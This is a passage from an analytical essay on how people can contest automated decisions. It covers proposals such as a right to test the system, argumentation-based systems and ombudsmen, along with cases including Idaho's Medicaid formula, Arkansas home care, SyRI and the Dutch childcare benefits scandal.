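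These figures don't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never sue. Plaintiffs who get evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases before those cases count as failures. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these problems and presents the results as a diagnosis of where challenges fail.

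The way Stewart found cases probably widened the gap. Some came from regulators' published enforcement actions, which the study included if they ended in a consent decree, a large settlement or a formal finding. Regulators can demand documents and seldom publicise unsuccessful investigations, so most cases from this source have both evidence and a successful outcome.

Stewart also coded every case alone. Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later and reached the same answer about evidence in 94 percent of them, which shows consistency but not that another researcher would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs who could make a specific, testable claim as having partial evidence and those whose claims stayed general as having none. This rule is a particular problem because people with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so the rule partly builds the result into the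 coding.

Finally, 11 cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 41 percent. The study's tables give the number of cases as both 11 and 13, and a dispute about LinkedIn salaries appears both as a case with evidence and as one without. If all 17 unresolved cases without evidence also succeeded, the success rate would rise to 64 percent, still well below 93 percent. There is probably a gap in success rates among cases that reach a court or regulator, but its size is very uncertain.

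Evidence isn't always enough, but the six suits against online platforms that Stewart uses to illustrate this are poor examples. Stewart says they failed despite full evidence because of Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But courts dismissed suits such as *Force v. Facebook* before the plaintiffs could demand internal records, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* on other grounds.

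### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes that people should be able to run altered versions of their own applications through the system that rejected them. This would let applicants choose which changes to test, whereas a lender that offers a counterfactual explanation chooses which change to mention.

1. The organisation tells her that an algorithm contributed materially to the decision, and she has 30 days to ask for access.
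2. She gets a test copy of the version that assessed her. If the organisation hasn't kept it, an adjudicator presumes in her favour.
3. She submits up to 50 altered applications. A standard set of 10 to 15 covers traits such as race, gender, age and disability, and she can design the rest.
4. For each one she sees the score, its margin of error and her percentile rank, but no code or training data.
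5. She can appeal if a change that shouldn't matter reverses the result or moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points. A shift of more than 5 points is enough if she was close to the pass mark, and so are three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination.
6. The organisation must justify the difference to an independent adjudicator.

In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises it to 0.58, and replacing the older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69.

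The graduation year gives her good grounds for an appeal, because it suggests that the system penalises older applicants. The other results are harder to interpret. The new name changes both her gender and her apparent ethnicity, so it doesn't show which one mattered. The newer technologies are different skills, which an employer may reasonably want.

The right would also help people who find mistakes in their files. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, couldn't show how much a wrong answer had affected his COMPAS score, but with a test copy he could have entered the correct answer and seen whether his score changed. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar "what-if" access for this purpose.

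Applicants might use the tests to learn what to lie about. Stewart replies, correctly, that 50 tests reveal very little of a complicated model. But they can reveal all of a simple one. The lender's formula from earlier, 300 + 4 × income − 2 × debt ratio, would take three tests: one with the applicant's real figures, one with $1,000 more income and one with a debt ratio one point higher. In general, a formula that adds up *n* weighted inputs takes *n* + 1 tests. Lenders can verify income and debts, so this is less of a problem for loans than it seems. It is a serious problem for fraud detection, where Stewart would let only licensed representatives or regulators run tests.

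Simple formulas also weaken the argument that testing protects trade secrets. A company could reveal less by returning only "pass" or "fail", but then Maria would not learn that a man's name raised her score by 0.16, because the new score, 0.58, is still a fail.

Organisations could cheat too. An employer might program the test copy to ignore names and dates that its live system uses, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits with unusual test cases, and penalties for treating tests differently from real applications.

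The cost is hard to predict. Stewart expects few people to use the right, since only about 4 percent of American credit users dispute their records each year, at a cost of $5 to $10 per dispute. But checking a record is much cheaper than deciding whether a hiring system's sensitivity to a word is justified. There could also be many appeals. By Stewart's estimate, about 8 percent of altered applications would cross even a stricter threshold of 20 percentile points. If the tests were independent, someone who ran ten would have a 57 percent chance of finding at least one such shift:

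1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

A shift found after many attempts is weak evidence, so the adjudicator should see all of an applicant's tests, not just the successful ones.

Privacy is a smaller problem if people test only their own data, though comparing themselves with real applicants could expose other people's data. The employer may also guess that an applicant has a disability if she tests the effect of one, so the hiring team shouldn't be able to see her tests.

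The closest precedent is fair housing testing in the United States, which began in 1968. Testers who are similar except for a characteristic such as race apply for the same home to see whether the landlord treats them differently. According to Stewart, the gaming that people feared never happened. But the testers are usually trained people from civil rights organisations, not people looking for a home.

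### Writing the right into law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but doesn't say how long they have to do so, how the organisation must respond or what counts as a good objection. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) sorts such rights by two features. The first is whether the law specifies the procedure in advance or leaves it to whoever applies the law. The second is whether the law guarantees only a process or also says what makes a decision wrong. Existing laws provide examples of all four combinations.

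| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details set in advance | US copyright takedowns: a user objects, and the platform restores the post within 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues | US credit card bills: a customer has 60 days to report certain kinds of error, and the card company has at most 90 days to correct or explain the charge |
| Details left open | GDPR Article 22: a right to contest, with no deadline or grounds | The EU "right to be forgotten": people can ask search engines to remove outdated or irrelevant results about them |

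The credit card law is probably the best model for loans and benefits. Both sides know what counts as an error, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount while the company investigates. But lawmakers can't list every error in advance, so a similar law for automated decisions would need a general ground for contesting decisions in which the system ignored relevant evidence. Applicants would also need access to evidence, because an applicant can't tell whether a model misjudged her as easily as a credit card customer can tell whether she bought a television.

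### Building systems that people can challenge

Other proposals change the system itself. Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed earlier research and drew up a list of features and practices that make AI "contestable by design", which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. The five features are:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- ways for people to adjust automated decisions interactively
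- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let affected people or outsiders examine the system.

The six practices are safeguards before launch, design methods that invite disagreement, quality checks during development, quality checks after launch, plans for reducing risk, and third-party oversight. A benefits agency might, for example, show a planned system to a union of seasonal workers, who could point out that it misreads irregular pay. This could prevent thousands of wrong decisions that would otherwise need separate appeals. But the agency could hold the meeting and change nothing, and the six practices give the union no way to require changes.

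Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer focus on justifying decisions under a norm, such as a statute or a lending policy. Their 2021 tool, Algocate, produces evidence for and against a disputed decision. If a loan applicant objected that her debts were low, such a tool could cite the lender's debt-to-income limit of 40 percent and her recorded ratio of 45 percent, so she would know which figure to dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to implement, because someone has to write out all the norms in logical form and rank the competing arguments by strength.

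Computational argumentation handles the ranking with numbers. The system stores a network of arguments that support or attack one another, each with a starting strength between 0 and 1. When a person attacks a premise or adds a new one, the software recalculates the result. One common method first combines the strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ of the arguments on the same side:

1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ).

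Let *a* be the combined strength of the attacks on an argument, *s* the combined strength of its support and *b* its starting strength. Its final strength is

*b* − *b* × (*a* − *s*) if the attacks are stronger, and

*b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *a*) if the support is stronger.

Suppose the argument for approving a loan starts with a strength of 0.5, and the lender approves if it finishes above 0.5. The applicant's missed payments attack the argument with a strength of 0.6, and her steady job supports it with a strength of 0.4. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the argument falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the lender refuses her. She then submits a letter from her employer about a payroll failure, which attacks the premise about missed payments with a strength of 0.8. That premise falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12. The support is now stronger by 0.28, so the argument for approval rises to 0.5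 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.64, and she gets the loan.

An ordinary scoring formula has no input for such a letter, so this is a considerable improvement. But the outcome depends on who decides how much the letter is worth. If it were worth 0.2 instead of 0.8, she would finish at 0.46 and lose. She needs it to be worth more than a third to win. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) proposes telling people which changes in strength, like this one, would produce a better outcome.

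*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system of this kind, ArgEval, built to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes arguments for and against each treatment, giving each argument a strength and the conditions under which it applies. For a new patient, the model only extracts facts such as age from the case notes. Ordinary software then removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates the result.

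Dejl and colleagues tested the system on 360 invented patients and judged its recommendations against rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version gave acceptable recommendations 88 percent of the time, about as often as a language model asked directly, and the worst did so 44 percent of the time. A user can correct an argument in the shared set, which changes the result for every later patient to whom it applies. They report that corrections prompted by a single case substantially improved the system's performance. A bad correction would also affect later patients, so someone has to approve the changes.

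*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes other current prototypes as feasible, but only in constrained settings. Even a polished version would not require a benefits office to accept a claimant's premise.

### Ombudsmen and shared advocates

An ombudsman, an independent official or body that investigates complaints, can give people a way to contest a decision outside the organisation that made it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers and can require a lender to provide records. Its decisions bind the lender if the customer accepts them. Many public ombudsmen can only make recommendations, and they can be misled, as Australia's ombudsman was about Robodebt.

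Abiri argues that reviewers need access to the system, published timelines and remedies that can fix rules as well as individual results. Meta's Oversight Board meets only part of this standard, because Meta has committed to following the board's rulings on particular posts but can reject its advice on policy.

Few people will design their own tests or look for weak premises in a network of arguments. Stewart therefore suggests publicly funded testing services, trained helpers in libraries and job centres, and licensed representatives who can examine sensitive systems in confidence. An advocate who helps a hundred rejected tenants also learns, as no single tenant could, which tests tend to reveal problems.

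| Proposal | What it supplies | What it leaves missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test the system | Evidence | A forum and a remedy, unless another law provides them |
| Detailed legal right with grounds | A forum, standards and usually a remedy | Evidence |
| Contestable design | Reasons, some evidence and an internal forum | Standards and an enforceable remedy |
| Justification tool | Reasons and standards | A forum, a remedy and proof that the data are right |
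| Argumentation system | Reasons, standards and a way to add evidence | A forum and a remedy |
| Ombudsman | A forum, often evidence and sometimes a remedy | Standards, if the law is vague |
| Shared advocates | Help with using whatever rights exist | Any right that the law doesn't already give |

A benefits agency could cover all five points with a detailed legal right, a test copy of its system and an ombudsman whose decisions it must follow.

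### What affected people ask for

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a consultation on AI ethics in Australia and found that most respondents wanted the same procedures as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. These procedures are a reasonable minimum, but they don't take advantage of the fact that people can rerun software with a different name or date of birth to see whether the decision changes.

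For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues sought more detail by interviewing 21 people who had let out their homes. The interviews again used Amsterdam's proposed system for scoring suspected illegal holiday rentals. Each participant read a fictional letter from their own city that accused them of letting their home illegally. The letter gave a first warning, mentioned a possible penalty of €21,750 and included a phone number for objections within six weeks. The researchers then showed participants information about the system's purpose, its data and the factors behind the score.

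Participants in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) wanted to receive information and discuss it with officials and with outsiders such as legal advisers. They also wanted to know who was responsible for what, and to get help with their objections from the city and from other people in the same position. Yurrita Semperena concludes that people's capacity to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties as well as on individual choice.

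Stewart's five points don't include help from other people, though he recognises the need for it in his proposals for advocates. The interviews are limited evidence, because the accusation was imaginary and Amsterdam had not started using the system by January 2024. Nine of the 21 participants also had backgrounds in computer science or engineering, and four in law. But if people with that much training want someone to talk to, a benefits claimant facing a fraud accusation probably needs that help more. An office with a small budget may therefore do more good by having a knowledgeable person answer the phone than by building a testing website.

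## Challenging the rule behind many decisions

A helpful person on the phone can correct a claimant's record, but not the formula that the office applies to it. Idaho, for example, used a formula to limit what it spent on home care for disabled adults under Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and software turned the answers into dollars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) gives part of the calculation for a woman known as K.C. It started from a fixed sum, subtracted an amount for her age and added one for her living situation:

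$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94.

If the assessor had entered the wrong age for K.C., she could have appealed and won. But if her age was right and the deduction for it was too large, a reviewer would find an accurate form and correct arithmetic, and she would lose, as would everyone else her age who appealed.

Proving that a formula is wrong also costs more than most people have at stake. Citron points out that the *Mathews* test deals poorly with this problem, because the cost of working out what a system does is high and fixed, while the benefit builds up over many cases. If an expert charges $40,000 to find a fault that costs each person $3,000 a year, no single appeal justifies the fee. But if the fault affects 500 people, together they lose $1.5 million a year, and a court that weighs one hearing at a time will never count that total.

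### When programmers make policy

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. *Bi-Metallic* allowed general rules to be made without individual hearings, and the comment process partly makes up for that. Citron argues that software can bypass both public comment and individual hearings, as it did when Colorado's programmers accidentally altered hundreds of rules.

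One of those changes made the state's software refuse Medicaid to some patients with breast or cervical cancer because of their income or assets, although neither federal nor state law set such limits. In Florida in 2005, people could apply for benefits only through an online form, which asked them to pick their status from a list. The list was coded without an entry for a relative applying on a child's behalf, so a grandmother raising her grandson couldn't apply for help that state law allowed him. Caseworkers couldn't override the form, and she couldn't appeal because the system never issued a refusal. Florida agreed to fix the form after a lawsuit.

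Citron calls her proposed replacements for the lost safeguards "technological due process." Agencies would publish their code, test it on hypothetical cases written by independent experts, and let the public comment on the design. They would also avoid automating policies that had never gone through public rulemaking. But turning a statute into code takes thousands of small choices, and no agency can invite comments on each one. An agency could, however, run the old and new versions of its code on the same past cases and publish any change that alters the results.

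### Arkansas and the missing notice

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced their judgment with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. Seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut care hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. It also held that they could challenge the rule in court without first going through individual appeals.

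They won in May 2018 on a narrow ground. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the department's public notice had not described the specific nature and significance of the new method. The judge barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the state, not only the seven, until it adopted the formula properly. Because the ruling was about notice, the department could comply without changing the formula.

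It did so within months. As the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, the department first tried an emergency rule, then invited comments, held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. The judge lifted the ban in October 2018. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting, and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment. The department switched to a different method in January 2019. About 30 people soon told Legal Aid of Arkansas that they had lost their place in the programme under the new method.

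A later case gave more protection to people who appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) describes three people whose care the department had cut while their appeals were pending. Under the settlement, care continues automatically for anyone who appeals by the deadline, unless they opt out.

### Idaho and the unreliable formula

The Idaho court went further and examined the formula itself. The state had started with 3,512 past records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that its software could use only 733, about a fifth. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The state knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people got too little. Its staff estimated that 10 to 15 percent did, or roughly 360 to 540 of the 3,600 participants.

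The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Staff had once reconsidered budgets by hand, and 62 percent of budgets rose as a result. The state then abolished the reconsiderations. The increases were a clear warning, although the 62 percent, like any reversal rate, isn't the formula's error rate.

In 2016 the court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process. It also found violations in the notices, which didn't explain the cuts, and in the appeals. People could get a higher budget on appeal only if their "health and safety" required it, which no regulation defined. Hearing officers could send a case back but couldn't change a budget. They also refused to let participants use the assessment booklet at hearings, because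 its publisher held the copyright. The court ordered the state to make sure that each person had someone suitable to help with an appeal before confirming a cut.

Replacing the formula has proved much harder than striking it down. A settlement approved in 2017 required the state to design a new one with "input from class members", in the judge's words as quoted by Courthouse News, and the state aimed to finish within two years. It chose a commercial assessment whose publisher would not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, and the publisher stopped working with the state. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction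 Option Overview* (2026) says the health department has had to go "back to square one".

In the meantime, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This has probably helped them more than the promise of a better formula. But someone who joined the programme recently may have no earlier, higher budget to keep.

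### SyRI and a law that nobody could check

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch authorities combine benefits, tax and other records to pick out people for fraud investigations. Civil rights groups and a trade union won a challenge to the legislation behind it in February 2020. Because they challenged the legislation itself, no individual had to prove that the system had wrongly flagged her. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is based on Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life.

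OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* notes that the court didn't ban risk scoring and accepted that fighting fraud was a "pressing social need". But the court objected that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. According to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the main reasons were that the system was too opaque, collected too much data and had purposes that were too vague. The University of Antwerp traces the problem to one article of the statute, which authorised the system without giving any insight into the risk model, so people couldn't verify how it worked.

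The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal. The claimants needed far less evidence of errors than those in Idaho, because secrecy was itself part of the violation. The drawback is that a government could meet much of the objection to secrecy with a more detailed law, even if that law described a poor model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and expected them to pay the rest. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents could prove total payments of only €11,700. They would have owed €10,000 under this "all or nothing" approach, but only €250 under a proportionate rule that let them keep 97.5 percent of the allowance.

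The authority also used a risk-detection algorithm to help choose whom to investigate. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the authority's anti-fraud policy wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters. About 11,000 parents faced extra checks because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

Appeals should have stopped the disproportionate demands, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving them even after their effects were known, as DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports. Each ruling was consistent with the court's reading of the law. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), argued that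 the law had never required that reading. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* covers the October 2019 rulings in which the court abandoned it. The court apologised in 2021.

Scoring by nationality was a serious wrong in itself, but the repayment rule turned a small discrepancy into a ruinous debt. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented this, and might have made it worse by finding more families with €300 missing from their paperwork.

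### Remedies that reach more than one person

| Remedy | What it adds to an appeal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and comment | Exposes a rule before it affects anyone | The agency listens and adopts the rule anyway |
| Impact assessment | Makes the agency look for groups the system could harm | The agency judges its own work |
| Participation by affected groups | Supplies facts that the designers lack | The group can't stop the system |
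| Outside audit | Finds errors that nobody has reported | The auditor checks the software but not the policy |
| Collective action | Spreads the cost of experts and lawyers | It takes years, and may end in a ruling on procedure alone |
| Re-opening past decisions | Reaches people who never complained | The agency has to work out who was harmed |

Audits and lawsuits have the best record of changing systems. Colorado's state auditor found at least one error in 72 percent of a sample of food stamp applications and 41 percent of a sample of Medicaid cases. Citron reports that the scale of the failure and the litigation that followed forced the state to spend heavily on finding and fixing faulty rules. Even so, the state did not correct the code behind the problem with cancer patients until March 2007, nearly two years after the *Denver Post* described it in May 2005.

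The evidence for public comment is weaker. Arkansas held its hearings and readopted the formula it was already using. It replaced that formula soon afterwards, but the timing doesn't show that the comments were the reason.

Amsterdam offers a better example of assessment and participation, which Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described in 2025. The city built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. It tested the model for bias and consulted a council that included benefit recipients, who opposed the idea. The city still ran a pilot on real applications. The model was biased against different groups from those in the earlier tests and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. The recipients had been right to object, but the pilot results seem to have persuaded the city, rather than their objections. An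 agency that assessed the model without a pilot would have missed these problems.

Re-opening past decisions can repair harm that the other remedies come too late to prevent. After Robodebt, Australia could cancel all debts based on averaged income together. The Dutch government has had to examine each family's circumstances, which takes much longer. By September 2024 it had received about 12,000 objections to its handling of compensation and settled 3,600, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024). More than 68,000 people have come forward as victims, and NL Times (2026) reported, citing sources, that 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. A government can pay quickly and accept such mistakes, or check each claim and make real victims wait. Since the state caused the harm and kept poor records of it, paying quickly is usually fairer.

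### One correction or one error in every case

Caputo argues that AI could make administration easier to scrutinise. If one of a thousand officials is biased, overturning one of that official's decisions does little about the rest. But if one system decides all the cases, a court can change every later decision by ordering that the system be corrected.

To make such correction possible, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each system that records its purpose, data, test results and changes. A "material" update, meaning one that significantly changes results, reasoning or who is affected, would require notice and an explanation. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed a proper audit, though claimants could still point to specific flaws. Idaho would have failed such an audit because it had done no regular testing.

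A correction to an automated system can affect many cases at once, but so can a mistake, as Caputo accepts. Suppose officials decide 100,000 cases a year and get 5 percent wrong, or 5,000. A system that replaces them gets 1 percent wrong, or 1,000. Then a faulty update makes it wrong in another 10 percent of cases, adding about 192 errors a week. If the agency takes 21 weeks to notice and fix the fault, the added errors cancel out the 4,000 the system would have avoided that year. Colorado took 22 months to correct the cancer rule after a newspaper described it.

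A single system also repeats its mistakes. If one official wrongly refuses an applicant, another may approve her when she reapplies, but the system will refuse her every time. But an auditor can spot the same error repeated 10,000 times more easily than thousands of unrelated ones. The argument for a single system therefore holds for agencies that test it often and fix errors quickly. They must also save the inputs to past decisions, because correcting the system doesn't help people it has already refused unless someone runs their cases again.

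An audit could also have passed the Dutch repayment rule by confirming that the software applied "all or nothing" exactly as written. Caputo would require agencies to disclose the value judgments built into a system, which would at least have made the rule visible. By the proposal's own test, the dossier will only add paperwork if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity.

### Predictions that should not be used at all

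Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan doubt that better scrutiny can fix some systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they criticise the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems, including COMPAS. They found that the same objections applied to all eight and that redesigning the systems would not easily resolve these objections.

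One objection is that an accurate prediction may not show what to do. A tool may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but a text message might be enough to get him there, with no need to jail him. Another is that developers often train a model to predict something other than what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. A third is that some outcomes are hard to predict with any method. In a 2020 study led by Matthew Salganik, 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or a family's eviction. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

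Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify using such a system, rather than critics having to prove it harmful. That seems right where the decision can take away someone's liberty or home. But removing the tool won't necessarily improve the decision, since a judge without a risk score still guesses who will reoffend, and may guess worse. The argument is strongest where an institution can avoid predicting altogether, for instance by basing its decision on present need or past conduct.

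The argument has less force against Idaho's formula, which was meant to estimate what care a person needs now, something a nurse can check by visiting. Fraud scores also fall outside a strict reading of the definition, because they concern what someone may already have done, but an agency can still choose to do without them. Suppose 2 percent of all families owe money, compared with 10 percent of those a model flags. A thousand random checks would find 20 debts, while a thousand targeted ones would find 100. Missing the other 80 is a significant loss, but random checks treat families equally and give an unbiased estimate of how common the problem is. The loss is easier to accept when the typical debt is €250.
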